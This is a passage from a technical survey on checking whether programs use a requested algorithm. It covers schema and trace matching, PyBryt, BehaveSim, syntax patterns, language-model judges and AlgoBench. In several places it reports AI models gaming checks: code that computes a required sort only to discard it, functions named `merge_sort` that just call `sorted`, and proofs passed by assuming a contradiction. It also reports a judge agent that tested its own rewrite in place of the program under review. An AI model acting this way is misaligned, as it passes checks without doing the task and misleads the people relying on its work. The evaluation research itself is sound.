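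In cross-validation, the combined method correctly labelled 357 of the same 368 programs (97.0%). It recognised 52 of the 54 merge sorts, 15 of the 19 insertion sorts with swaps, and 12 of the 13 selection sorts that swap in the inner loop.

That accuracy covers only algorithms for which the tree has a label. When the method finds no schema, it sends the whole program to the tree, which must assign one of its labels. The combination therefore loses the schema method's main advantage. For checking a requested algorithm, it would be safer to have a person review programs without a matching schema.

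Taherkhani's dissertation recommends a similar division of work, in which the teacher examines only the programs that Aari does not recognise as the requested algorithm. This saves time but leaves false acceptances undetected. Taherkhani suggests that teachers also check a random sample of accepted programs to estimate how common these errors are.

### Using the method on AI-written code

Accuracy on students' programs may not carry over to AI-written code. Language models are trained on many textbook implementations, which could make their programs easier to recognise than a beginner's. But the tests can fail on code written in a different style. A selection sort in Python might find each minimum with the built-in `min` function, so the code has no most-wanted holder to detect. A common Python quicksort joins its sorted parts after the recursive calls, so the original tree would probably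 label it merge sort.

Extending the method to other tasks also takes work. Midolo and Tramontana (2023) criticise this kind of classifier because its features are closely tied to sorting and each new label requires retraining. The dissertation's larger tree shows that the method can recognise other algorithms, but Taherkhani had to design new schemas and beacons for them, and the role detector was less accurate on them than on sorting algorithms.

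Reliable labels could still help people who review unfamiliar code. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports an experiment with 56 participants in which labels naming the algorithms raised the median comprehension score by about 23% but did not make people faster. A wrong label, such as one that calls `Arrays.sort` a bubble sort, would be more likely to confuse reviewers than to help them.

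## Anagram programs: comparing the values computed during a run

Aari never runs the programs it labels, so it can miss a known algorithm written in an unusual style. *Feedback Generation for Performance Problems in Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2014) compares the values that students' programs compute when they are run. Programs that look different can compute the same values in the same order, which suggests they use the same strategy.

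The researchers wanted to advise people whose programs worked but were slow. They used Pex4Fun, a website that set programming puzzles in the language C#. One puzzle asks whether two strings are anagrams, meaning that rearranging the characters of one gives the other. Of the 290 correct programs, 261 were slower than necessary. The paper discusses three slow strategies in detail:

| Strategy | What the program does | Ways of writing it |
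|---|---|---|
| Counting | For each character in one string, counts how often it occurs in both | A hand-written loop, a C# query, a library call that splits the string |
| Sorting | Sorts both strings and compares them | Binary insertion sort, bubble sort, a library sort |
| Removing | Deletes each character of one string from the other | A library call, recursion, a hand-written loop |

A faster program goes through each string once, tallies its characters in an array, and compares the tallies. This takes time proportional to the length of the strings. The paper says that all nine slow examples take quadratic time, which is doubtful for the library sort. Library sorts usually take O(n log n) time, which is still slower than tallying.

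Programmers need different advice depending on the strategy they used. Someone who used counting should move the counting out of the main loop, while someone who used removing needs a better data structure. Running time can't show which advice to give, because different strategies can slow down at the same rate.

### Marking the values that matter

The teacher takes a program that uses a particular strategy and marks its *key values*, the intermediate results that identify the strategy, with a command called `observe`. The marked program is the *specification*. Translated into Python and condensed, the one for sorting looks like this:

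```python
def anagram_by_sorting(s, t):
    if choice1:
        s = s.upper()
    letters = sorted(s, reverse=choice2)
    observe(letters)
```

It returns no answer because unit tests have already checked the students' answers. It marks only one sorted string because two anagrams become identical when sorted.

The tool then checks a student's program in four steps:

1. It adds code to the program that records the value of every expression and where in the code it came from.
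2. It runs the program and the specification on the same inputs, usually one or two per puzzle.
3. It tries to pair each marked expression in the specification with a different expression in the student's program.
4. It reports a match if, with one such pairing, the marked values appear in the student's trace in the same order on every input. Other values may come in between.

For the counting strategy, the key values include the characters the program examines and the totals it reaches. Given "aba" and "baa", the program first counts a in each string. It examines a, b, a and gets 2, then examines b, a, a and gets 2 again. It repeats this for b, which occurs once in each string, and for the final a in "aba". A hand-written loop and a C# query both produce this sequence of 24 values.

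The pairing in step 3 makes accidental matches less likely. Single letters and small numbers occur all over a trace, so a program could easily produce the right sequence by combining values from unrelated expressions. With the pairing, all the values from one marked expression must come from the same place in the student's code. (The tool relaxes this in some cases, such as when a student computes the value in different branches of an `if` statement.)

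Finding a pairing can be slow. One puzzle about sorting strings had about 10²⁶ possible pairings. The tool first ruled out individual pairs of expressions whose values did not match, which left at most 866 complete pairings to try. Checking a program usually took less than half a second.

Gulwani and colleagues used a stricter rule to recognise efficient strategies, because a slow program can compute all the key values of a fast one and then do unnecessary work. Under this rule, paired expressions must produce the same number of values, and the specification must account for every loop iteration and library call in the student's program.

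### Covering variants with yes-or-no choices

Small differences in the code can change the key values. One student's bubble sort put the characters in descending order, so it never produced the ascending list. The specification above allows for this with `choice2`, and `choice1` allows for programs that convert the string to capitals first. The tool tries every combination of settings and accepts a program that matches any of them.

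A specification with *n* yes-or-no choices covers 2ⁿ variants. The sorting specification has two choices, so it covers four variants. The removal specification covers eight because it has three choices: which string to loop over, whether to go forwards or backwards, and which end of the other string to search from. No puzzle needed more than three choices.

Teachers can also define when two values count as equal. One student replaced each removed character with `#`, and another used a space. The specification for removing characters compares only the letters that remain, so it accepts both. However, a definition that ignores too many differences could also accept a program that uses another strategy.

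### How much work it took, and how often it was right

The researchers tested the method on three existing Pex4Fun puzzles and on 21 new ones that they set for a university course with 47 students:

| Source | Correct programs | Strategies | Programs inspected | Time spent on specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing puzzles | 2,316 | 16 | 66 | 95 minutes |
| 21 course puzzles | 732 | 66 | 149 | 266 minutes |

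The researchers inspected a program only when it matched no existing specification. If it used a new strategy, they wrote a new specification; otherwise, they widened an old one. They inspected about 3% of the programs for the existing puzzles but 20% of those from the course, where each puzzle had only about 35 correct programs. The method saves the most work when many people solve the same problem.

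The times also come from people who designed the specification language. The researchers did not test it with other teachers, who would probably need longer.

The paper reports that the tool matched every program with the right strategy. The researchers checked the matches by hand, but they had also written the specifications and widened them whenever a program failed to match. The perfect score therefore shows that their language could describe all 82 strategies, but not how accurately a fixed set of specifications would classify new programs.

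The inspection counts give a rough estimate of the false rejections. If each of the 16 strategies for the existing puzzles took one inspection to discover, then in the other 50 inspections an existing specification had wrongly rejected the program. For the course, the same calculation gives 83 false rejections, or about 11% of the programs. Without a person to widen the specifications, the tool would have rejected at least that many.

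False acceptances are harder to find because they don't trigger an inspection. Gulwani and colleagues found none but acknowledge that a program could match on the chosen inputs and behave differently on others.

A poor choice of input can also cause a false acceptance. If the first string is "aab", which is already in order, a counting program that copies it into an array produces the sorted list without sorting, and could match the specification for sorting. The researchers therefore warn teachers not to use sorted inputs.

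### Why three different sorts match

Binary insertion sort, bubble sort and the library sort all match the sorting specification because the specification marks only the finished list. This is the right result for the anagram puzzle, where the advice is not to sort at all. If a programmer asked for an anagram checker that sorts both strings, any of the three would satisfy the request.

If the programmer asked for a program that uses bubble sort, the same specification would wrongly accept the other two. Gulwani and colleagues recognise this and say that a teacher who sets a sorting exercise should distinguish between the algorithms. To do that, the teacher has to mark something that happens during the sort, such as the list after each swap.

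Here is what that records for a bubble sort that moves from left to right, swapping neighbours that are out of order, and for the usual one-list selection sort:

| Starting list | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 3, 2], [1, 2, 3] | [1, 3, 2], [1, 2, 3] |
| [2, 3, 1] | [2, 1, 3], [1, 2, 3] | [1, 3, 2], [1, 2, 3] |
| [3, 2, 1] | [2, 3, 1], [2, 1, 3], [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |

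The table omits swaps of an element with itself. On [3, 1, 2], the traces are identical, so this input cannot distinguish the two algorithms. The same is true of the three starting orders not shown. On [3, 2, 1], bubble sort makes three swaps and selection sort makes one.

Even with the input [3, 2, 1], bubble sort would match a specification based on selection sort under the basic matching rule, which allows extra values. Selection sort records only [1, 2, 3], which is also the last list in bubble sort's trace. Starting from [2, 3, 1] avoids this, because each trace then contains a list that the other lacks. Requiring the same number of swaps would also distinguish the two algorithms on [3, 2, 1].

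Another solution is to record different events, such as comparisons instead of swaps. On [3, 1, 2], bubble sort compares 3 with 1, then 3 with 2, then 1 with 2. Selection sort compares 3 with 1, then 1 with 2, then 3 with 2. The comparison logs therefore differ, even though both algorithms make the same swaps on this input.

Insertion sort with swaps, which ten of the Finnish students wrote, is harder to distinguish from this bubble sort. Their swap traces are the same for every list of three different numbers. They first differ on lists of four, such as [4, 2, 1, 3], where the third swap gives [2, 1, 3, 4] in bubble sort and [1, 2, 4, 3] in insertion sort. Counting swaps can't distinguish the two algorithms, because each swap of neighbours corrects exactly one out-of-order pair and both therefore need the same number.

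*Dynamic Neural Program Embeddings for Program Repair* (Wang, Singh and Su, 2017) gives a longer example with the list [8, 5, 1, 4, 3]. Its bubble sort and insertion sort have nearly identical code, and each makes eight swaps. The two programs produce the same lists after each of the first two swaps, different lists after each of the next three, and the same lists again after each of the last three. An evaluator who looked only at the start and end of the traces would conclude that the programs used the same algorithm.

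A drawback of recording more detail is that it can also separate two versions of the same algorithm. A bubble sort that moves from right to left turns [3, 2, 1] into [3, 1, 2], then [1, 3, 2], then [1, 2, 3]. Only the final list appears in the left-to-right version's trace. A specification for bubble sort would need a yes-or-no choice for the direction, or it would reject one of the two versions.

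The fake `mergeSort` from the previous section shows the opposite problem. It calls itself on each half and then uses Java's library to sort the whole range. If the evaluator records the list at the end of each call, the fake produces the same trace as a real merge sort that splits the list in the same places, because both leave the same range sorted. To distinguish them, the evaluator would have to record the individual steps of the merge or the library calls.

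### Marked values in Python

Pyles, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to Python assignments in *PyBryt*. The teacher marks values in a reference program and, for each one, writes a message to show the student if the value appears or is missing. The tool, PyBryt, records the values the student's code computes and looks for the marked ones.

One PyBryt example asks for insertion sort. A student who calls `sorted` instead passes the unit test, but PyBryt reports that the result is correct and the steps of insertion sort are missing, because the library call returns the finished list without showing the intermediate ones. For a nearly correct insertion sort, PyBryt reports that the inner loop works but the outer loop stops too early, which is more useful to the student than a failed test.

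In another example, the task is to find the median, and the reference program marks the sorted list and its length. A program that calls NumPy's `median` function returns the right answer but produces neither value, so PyBryt flags it. A program that sorts the list with Python's built-in method and then finds the middle passes. As with the anagrams, the choice of sort counts as an implementation detail.

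PyBryt also lets a teacher mark values that should *not* appear. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, the teacher can flag programs that produce the sorted list, because sorting is unnecessary. The teacher would again have to use an unsorted input, or PyBryt could flag every program.

Neither PyBryt nor the basic rule for anagram programs checks that the answer depends on the marked values. A program could run a complete insertion sort on a copy of the list, ignore the result and return `sorted(xs)`. A student has little reason to do this, but language models did much the same in some of their Project Euler solutions.

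Pyles and colleagues give no error rates, since they had not yet evaluated PyBryt in a classroom. They note that it is unsuitable for parallel programs and programs that use very large objects, and that it could make slow programs excessively slow.

A simpler run-time check can limit library use. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes a tool that records which classes the reference solution uses as it runs, then restricts students to those classes and any others the teacher permits. A list of permitted classes is harder to evade than a ban on two function names, such as the one in `top_k`.

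### Traces of AI-written code

Researchers have recently begun to compare traces of code written by language models. *EnvTrace* (2025) runs code for controlling scientific instruments in a simulator and compares the changes it makes to the instruments' settings with those made by reference code. In one test, GPT-4o's code called a different function from the reference, but all 94 changes matched, and it scored 97%, losing points for slight differences in timing. This is a sensible test of what the instruments do, but it doesn't record how the program calculated the settings.

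Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, came closer to identifying algorithms. Their method, BehaveSim, records the sequence of partial solutions that a program produces, such as the successive states of a list during sorting. Instead of requiring an exact match, it gives two sequences X and Y a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − DTW(X, Y) / min(|X|, |Y|)

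Here |X| and |Y| are the lengths of the sequences. DTW stands for *dynamic time warping*, which finds the in-order alignment of the two sequences with the smallest total distance. A state in one sequence can pair with several in the other. For lists, the distance between two states is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the largest number possible. BehaveSim averages the score over many inputs.

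Any two different orders of three numbers are two edits apart, so the distance between states in the bubble and selection sorts above is always 0 or 1. On [3, 1, 2], the two sorts have identical traces, so their similarity is 1.

On [3, 2, 1], bubble sort has four states, including the starting list, and selection sort has two. The first and last states match, but bubble sort's two middle states have no match in selection sort, so the distance is 2. Dividing by the shorter length, also 2, gives 1, so the similarity is 0. The average similarity over all six starting orders is 0.78, which is high for two different algorithms, mostly because the lists are so short.

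Zhang and Lu tested BehaveSim on 30 hand-picked pairs of programs. Six pairs behaved the same despite having different code, including a recursive and an iterative bubble sort, and two versions of merge sort, and all six scored 1.00. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored between 0.29 and 0.79, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have separated the two groups in these examples.

Other pairs in the same set are harder to judge. Two breadth-first searches of a tree, one visiting left branches first and the other right, scored 0.69. Some pairs of different sorting algorithms scored higher, so any cut-off low enough to count the two searches as the same algorithm would also count some different sorts as the same. Two matrix multiplications that differed only in the order of their loops scored 0.32.

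Zhang and Lu intended these pairs to count as different behaviour. But Jangra and Muresan (2026) argue in *DivAlgo* that changing the loop order in matrix multiplication does not create a genuinely different algorithm. A programmer who asked for breadth-first search would probably accept either version unless the request specified the order.

The level of detail also affected the scores here. On pairs with the same output but different behaviour, the average similarity was 0.46 when BehaveSim used every partial solution and 0.74 when it used the fewest that Zhang and Lu tried. Traces that recorded every variable separated same-behaviour pairs from different-behaviour pairs less clearly. The two groups' average scores differed by at most 0.13, compared with 0.54 for BehaveSim, although the method of comparing the traces had also changed.

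They then applied BehaveSim to 30 programs that GPT-5-Nano had written for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. Two of the programs looked quite different but behaved alike. One was supposed to consider the future potential of each city, but a bug set those values to zero. The other gave distance so much weight that no other factor affected its choices. As a result, both programs went to the nearest unvisited city each time.

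This is a clear advantage over reading the code. The first program contains code for looking ahead, so a person or a structural check could easily conclude that it did. The experiment did not involve a requested algorithm, but an evaluator could use BehaveSim to compare a program with a reference algorithm.

BehaveSim works only when a program builds its answer in steps that an evaluator can record and compare. Jangra and Muresan found that it told algorithms apart much better than their own model, which compares the text of programs. They did not use it for their collection of contest problems because many of those problems have no such steps.

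Language models labeled each solution's approach. When models were asked to use an approach other than their usual one, the share of solutions with a matching label rose from 15.4% to only 34.7%. Some of the remaining solutions may have followed the request but received the wrong label, and there was no trace-based check to find them.

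## Algorithms in open-source Java: syntax patterns and language-model judges

A *language-model judge* is a language model asked to decide whether code meets a requirement. It takes much less preparation than Aari or the anagram specifications, because the evaluator only has to name the algorithm in a prompt. CIFE and NeoCoder both use judges, but their accuracy checks provide little evidence of how accurate the judges are on any particular algorithm.

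In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) compared three judges with human labels on about 73,500 methods from open-source Java projects. The study aimed to help programmers understand unfamiliar code, and nobody had requested an algorithm. But the researchers asked the models what an evaluator would ask, for example whether a method implements bubble sort.

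The methods came from BigCloneEval, a benchmark for tools that detect duplicated code. Its creators searched 365 million lines of Java for methods that might do one of 43 jobs, and three people labelled the candidates by hand. Neumüller and colleagues chose seven of the jobs: bubble sort, binary search, prime factors, greatest common divisor, Fibonacci numbers, palindromes and matrix transposition. About 1.4% of the methods implemented the algorithm in question.

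The choice of tasks limits what the results can show about whether code uses a requested algorithm. Bubble sort and binary search are methods, but the other five names mainly describe a result, so a judge mostly has to recognise what the code computes. For example, a program can check for a palindrome by reversing the string or by comparing characters from both ends, and either would presumably count.

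### Two prompts

The judges were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all released in 2024. The simpler prompt showed the model a method, asked "Does the snippet implement" the named algorithm, and told it to answer only yes or no. The other prompt asked for a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does not implement the algorithm |
| 1 | Has similarities, but is most likely something else |
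| 2 | Appears to implement it, but may not match it fully |
| 3 | Most likely implements it, with minor variations |
| 4 | Implements it |

The researchers then chose a threshold and accepted every method that scored at or above it. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Neither prompt defines the algorithm, so the model uses its own definition of bubble sort. The scale also mixes the model's confidence with how closely the code follows the standard version. A model with high confidence that the code is an unusual bubble sort could reasonably answer 3 or 4.

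### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a project has 10 bubble sorts among its 1,000 methods. A judge accepts 12 methods, and 9 of them are bubble sorts. *Precision* is the share of accepted methods that are bubble sorts, 9/12 or 75%. *Recall* is the share of bubble sorts that the judge accepts, 9/10 or 90%. The three false acceptances lower precision, and the one false rejection lowers recall.

*F1* combines the two:

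F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 82%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A judge with 100% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 18%, though the ordinary average of the two is 55%. Accuracy would be useless for this data, since a judge that rejected all 1,000 methods would be right 99% of the time.

Neumüller and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the seven algorithms and averaged the results with equal weight. In the main test set, 343 methods transpose a matrix and only 15 find prime factors, so one prime-factor method affects the average far more than one matrix method.

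The precision figures are lower bounds. The original text search probably missed some implementations, and nobody labelled the methods it missed. If a judge finds an unlabelled bubble sort, that counts as a false acceptance. The true precision could be much higher, but these data aren't enough to tell.

### Examples in the prompt

With the basic score prompt, the three models had average F1 scores of 67–70%, and the yes-or-no prompt did about as well. All three accepted code too readily, with recall of 80–91% but precision of only 59–67%.

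Raising the threshold improved precision more for some models than for others. GPT-4o mini and Llama stayed just below 70% precision even at a threshold of 4. Mixtral's precision rose more, from 59% (with 90% recall) at a threshold of 3 on the main test set to 87% (with 69% recall) at a threshold of 4 on a smaller held-out set.

For each setting, the researchers reported the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same labels they used for scoring. This inflates the results a little. An evaluator without labelled programs would have to guess the threshold.

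The researchers also tried putting worked examples in the prompt. Some were correct implementations. Others were look-alikes, such as insertion sort or selection sort presented as code that is *not* bubble sort, and linear search as code that is not binary search. In a preliminary test, look-alikes generally helped more than unrelated code. The table gives the average F1 for each prompt:

| Added to the score prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 | Mixtral |
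|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Two look-alikes | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Two correct implementations | 76% | 77% | 75% |
| Four of each | 77% | 78% | 75% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 68% | 67% | 72% |

Two correct implementations gave most of the benefit. Eight examples added at most a point and roughly doubled the time per method.

The look-alikes appeared only as examples in the prompt. The published averages do not show how often a judge mistook an insertion sort for a bubble sort, the error an evaluator would worry about most.

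Asking the models to reason step by step was slow and mostly didn't help. Llama took about 22 seconds per method instead of a third of a second, and its recall fell from 80% to 65%. Mixtral improved, but possibly in part because the researchers tested this prompt on a reduced data set with fewer unrelated methods, which probably made high precision easier to reach.

### A pattern for prime factors

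A programmer can describe an algorithm's structure and search for it instead of asking a model. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (Neumüller, Straub and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2024) introduced a language for such descriptions. The programmer writes a pattern that lists the algorithm's key features, and a tool looks for them in each method's syntax tree.

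This method finds prime factors by dividing out each number in turn. Given 12, it returns 2, 2, 3.

```java
static List<Integer> factors(int n) {
    List<Integer> found = new ArrayList<>();
    for (int d = 2; d <= n; d++)
        while (n % d == 0) {
            found.add(d);
            n = n / d;
        }
    return found;
}
```

In plain words, the paper's pattern for this algorithm is:

```
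a method that contains
  a loop whose condition uses < or <=, which contains
    a loop whose condition uses NUM % INDEX or NUM / INDEX, which contains
      an assignment to NUM, with INDEX somewhere on the right
```

The tool first matches the outer loop by its condition, `d <= n`. The inner loop's condition contains `n % d`, so the tool records that NUM stands for `n` and INDEX for `d`. The pattern then requires an assignment to the same `n` that uses the same `d`, and the tool finds `n = n / d`. Wildcards let it skip everything else, including the list and the call to `add`. Renaming the variables would not change the result.

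The pattern allows only `<` and `<=`, so it would miss a version whose outer loop runs while `n > 1`. It also doesn't check what a method returns, so it would accept one that divides out the factors in this way but returns only the largest.

A pattern can also match code that does not work. The paper suggests allowing an `if` in place of the inner loop to cover programs that list each factor only once. But its example of such a program sets `n` to the remainder of the division. Given 12, it finds 2, sets `n` to 0 and stops. The unit tests in a two-stage check would catch this error.

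The researchers wrote patterns for six algorithms, using up to three reference programs from the web for each. They compared the patterns with a small version of Meta's CodeLlama, which saw one correct implementation and one unrelated method in its prompt:

| Algorithm | Pattern: precision | Pattern: recall | CodeLlama: precision | CodeLlama: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 78% | 86% | 10% | 95% |
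| Greatest common divisor | 35% | 61% | 25% | 87% |
| Fibonacci | 100% | 100% | 72% | 99% |
| Palindrome | 99% | 94% | 33% | 99% |
| Bubble sort | 79% | 97% | 7% | 97% |
| Binary search | 68% | 23% | 4% | 98% |

The average F1 was 74% for the patterns and 35% for CodeLlama, which also took 17 to 376 times as long.

Unlike a language-model judge, a syntax pattern can recognize only the variants its author thought of. The Fibonacci pattern covers only the recursive version, so it would reject a correct program that uses a loop. Its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other code, because the benchmark's Fibonacci methods are all recursive and very similar. The binary search pattern missed 311 of 403 implementations. The researchers had based it on only two reference programs and suspect that they overlooked a common way of writing the algorithm.

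Syntax patterns still recognise far more variation between implementations than tools that search for copied code. In pairs of methods that implement the same algorithm, the patterns found both methods 62% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the best of four such tools.

### Filter first, then ask the model

The 2026 study combined the two approaches. A filter that takes little compute discards methods that are unlikely to implement the algorithm, and the model judges only the rest. The filter can be much looser than a full pattern because the model can reject what gets through.

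The researchers tried four filters. The loosest matches keywords. For bubble sort, a method passes if it contains "bubble" or "sort", or at least three common names such as `arr`, `temp` and `i`. A stricter keyword filter leaves out the most generic words. A third filter checks for a few key structural features, such as nested loops with array access for bubble sort. The last filter uses the full patterns from the earlier paper.

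| Filter | Methods discarded | Real implementations lost | Average F1 with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 67–70% |
| Loose keywords | 72.4% | 18 | 68–70% |
| Stricter keywords | 89.8% | 131 | 68–70% |
| Key structure | 97.1% | 99 | up to 73% |
| Full patterns (six algorithms) | 97.5% | 239 | 78–79% |

The researchers estimate that the structural filter would cut Mixtral's run with eight examples from about 19 hours to 33 minutes.

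The filters can also improve the verdicts, because they remove some methods that the judge would wrongly accept. But they also discard some real implementations, which the judge then has no chance to accept. The full patterns lost 239 real implementations, of which 218 were binary searches.

Neumüller and colleagues report F1 gains of up to 12 points from filtering with the full patterns, but the averages they compare cover different sets of algorithms. There was no full pattern for transposing a matrix, so the researchers left that algorithm out of the filtered average but kept it in the unfiltered one. The structural filter covered all seven algorithms and raised F1 by 3–5 points.

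The researchers had tuned their filters on the main test set, so they repeated some of the tests on held-out methods. The full patterns reached an F1 of 76% alone and 81% with each of the three models. The researchers did not retest the structural filter on these methods.

Making 97% fewer calls doesn't help an evaluator who has only one program to check. Running both checks is still useful, because the evaluator could read the code personally when the results differ.

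### Reading the code or reading the name

A judge that sees a method called `bubbleSort` might accept it without looking further. To test this, Neumüller and colleagues replaced the identifiers in the code with random names and repeated the basic score prompt:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% → 65% | 92% → 88% | 68% → 71% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% → 79% | 80% → 84% | 70% → 79% |
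| Mixtral | 59% → 76% | 90% → 85% | 67% → 77% |

The models still recognised most implementations with the names hidden, so their judgements did not depend on names alone. All three F1 scores improved, and Llama and Mixtral gained slightly more than they had from two examples in the prompt. The improvement is more convincing because the researchers kept the thresholds that had worked best with the original names.

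The paper's table shows Llama's recall rising by four points, although the paper says that recall fell for every model. The gain in precision is more important. The researchers suggest that names had misled the models, for example when a method called `sort` did not contain a bubble sort.

AI-written code is especially likely to have misleading names. A model asked for `merge_sort` will normally give its function that name, even if the function only calls `sorted`. The name repeats the request and doesn't show whether the code complies, so an evaluator loses little information by hiding it. The evaluator should keep the names of library functions, however, because the call to `sorted` is evidence that the function doesn't implement merge sort itself.

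Random names may also bias the judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges assessing whether Python code was correct became more favourable when variables had random names, and that longer names strengthened the effect. In the Java study, precision rose despite any such leniency. Still, an evaluator should first test the renaming on some programs with known labels.

### A code base is different from a single request

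Precision depends on how common the algorithm is, so these figures do not carry over directly to checking whether code uses a requested algorithm. For example, CodeLlama accepted 162 of the 167 real bubble sorts and 2,233 of the 23,287 other methods. Its false acceptance rate was just under 10%, but the other methods outnumbered the bubble sorts by about 139 to 1, so only 7% of the methods it accepted were bubble sorts.

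If a teacher asks for bubble sort and half the submissions use it, then with the same two error rates, 91% of the programs the judge accepts would be bubble sorts. The judge could therefore be reasonable for marking homework, even though it is too unreliable for searching a large project.

The error rates would probably change too. Most of the 23,287 methods presumably have nothing to do with sorting, so they are easy to reject. A program that passes the unit tests without using the requested bubble sort must sort the list another way, perhaps with insertion sort or a library call. Judges would find these programs harder to tell from bubble sort, but the Java studies do not measure how much harder.

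### Newer judges

Models have improved considerably since 2024. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, whether short Python programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any fault.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the original programs and scoring, the average false rejection rate for a plain verdict fell from 41.9% with the older models to 14.9%. With the longer prompt, it fell from 60.7% to 20.3%.

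Some of those rejections were right. Farrag found that 79 programs that had passed an audit as correct failed on valid inputs. After Farrag corrected the labels and added some Java programs, the models rejected only 3.7% of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone, and 5.9% with the longer prompt. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs. The labelling errors had made the judges look less accurate than they were, and missing labels may have done the same in the Java study.

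Farrag also tested a coding agent that could run programs as a judge. It accepted no faulty programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, not the one it was reviewing.

These error rates are low, but they only measure how well the judge finds bugs. A judge could be excellent at that and still accept `return sorted(xs)` as merge sort.

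*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to implement 77 textbook algorithms and prove that the code meets a formal specification. A computer checks each proof, which covers every valid input. But bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy the specification for sorting, so the study also used a language model to judge whether each verified program used the intended algorithm.

In the verification language Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash produced verified solutions to 43 of the 77 problems, and the judge rejected 12 of those solutions. In Lean, another verification language, the judge rejected nine of GPT-5.3 Codex's 18 verified solutions. Some rejected solutions used a trick to pass verification, such as assuming a contradiction. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as union-find (a structure that tracks which items belong to the same group) without the step that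 keeps later searches short. The rejection counts include both kinds, so they are only an upper limit on how often the judge found a wrong algorithm.

*Maestro* (2026), which also produces programs with proofs, similarly instructs its judge to enforce any method the request specifies and to reject brute-force substitutes.

There is little direct evidence on whether a judge can tell two algorithms apart. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compared written plans for solving contest problems with the official solutions. An expert considered 15 of the plans correct and noted whether each used the official approach or a different one. The judge agreed with the expert on 11 of the 15. The sample is small, and the judge read plans instead of code. Maveli and colleagues' two judges also disagreed about techniques, which is another reason for caution.

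Judges do better on some other kinds of instruction. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents obey constraints such as which files they may change, a judge agreed with the human consensus 89.4% of the time (kappa 0.78). The benchmark uses fixed rules for simpler questions, such as whether the code imports a forbidden module. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had damaged its working environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking everything it did across long logs. AlgoBench, which tests models on contest problems, does not rely on a model's verdict.

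## AlgoBench: contest problems that need a different algorithm

Programming contest problems rarely name the algorithm they require. They give the largest possible input and a time limit, and contestants work out which algorithms are fast enough. As Chambon, Roziere and colleagues explain in *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a problem with up to 300,000 numbers and a one-second limit needs an O(n log n) solution, because a quadratic one would take roughly 10¹¹ operations.

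AlgoBench, which Song, Cai and Zhao released in mid-2026, tests whether models switch algorithms when the old one stops working. The researchers take a known contest problem, alter it until its standard solution fails, and give the new version to a model. They test the model's program, then use an automatic verifier to check whether it has the required complexity.

### From prefix sums to a lazy segment tree

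In one of the original problems, the program receives a list of up to 100,000 numbers and must find the sums of up to 100,000 ranges within it. The standard solution uses *prefix sums*, the running totals from the start of the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the totals are 3, 4, 8, 9, 14. The sum of the second to fourth numbers is the fourth total minus the first, 9 − 3 = 6. Once the program has computed the totals, it can find each sum with one subtraction.

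In the altered problem, some operations add a value to every number in a range, and others return the *largest* number in a range. There can be 200,000 numbers and 200,000 operations. Subtracting totals does not give a maximum. The totals would also be slow to maintain, since adding to the first number changes every total, and 200,000 such updates would mean 40 billion changes.

The new reference algorithm is a *lazy segment tree*. The top of the tree stores the maximum of the whole list, the next level stores the maximum of each half, and so on down to single numbers. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, the top holds 4 and the halves hold 3 and 4. To add 2 to the first half, the program raises that half's maximum to 5, updates the top to 5, and leaves a note that the numbers below still need the addition. It passes the note down only when a later operation needs those numbers. Each operation takes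 O(log n) time because the number of levels grows with log n. A tree over 200,000 numbers has about 18 levels.

AlgoBench defines ten kinds of alteration. Some raise the input limit, and others break a *greedy* algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. For example, a greedy algorithm can find the largest set of non-overlapping intervals by repeatedly taking the interval that finishes first among those that don't overlap earlier choices. If each interval has a type and the problem limits how often the type can change, that rule no longer works, and the new solution uses *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer from stored answers to smaller problems.

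A new problem must pass four checks:

1. The old solution fails at least one category of tests.
2. A new reference solution agrees with a slow, exhaustive one on at least 1,000 small inputs.
3. The problem is not a close paraphrase of the original, and it needs a different algorithm or complexity.
4. The verifier confirms the new reference solution's complexity.

Passing the first check does not show that a new problem rules out the old *method*. In the range example, the old program would fail almost any test because it prints sums where the new problem requires maxima. The researchers also report that the old solution still passes on 3.2% of the accepted problems, which this check should have prevented.

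### Three layers of evidence

The verifier first estimates complexity from the syntax tree, using nested loops, recursion and array sizes. For instance, two nested loops that each run n times suggest O(n²) time.

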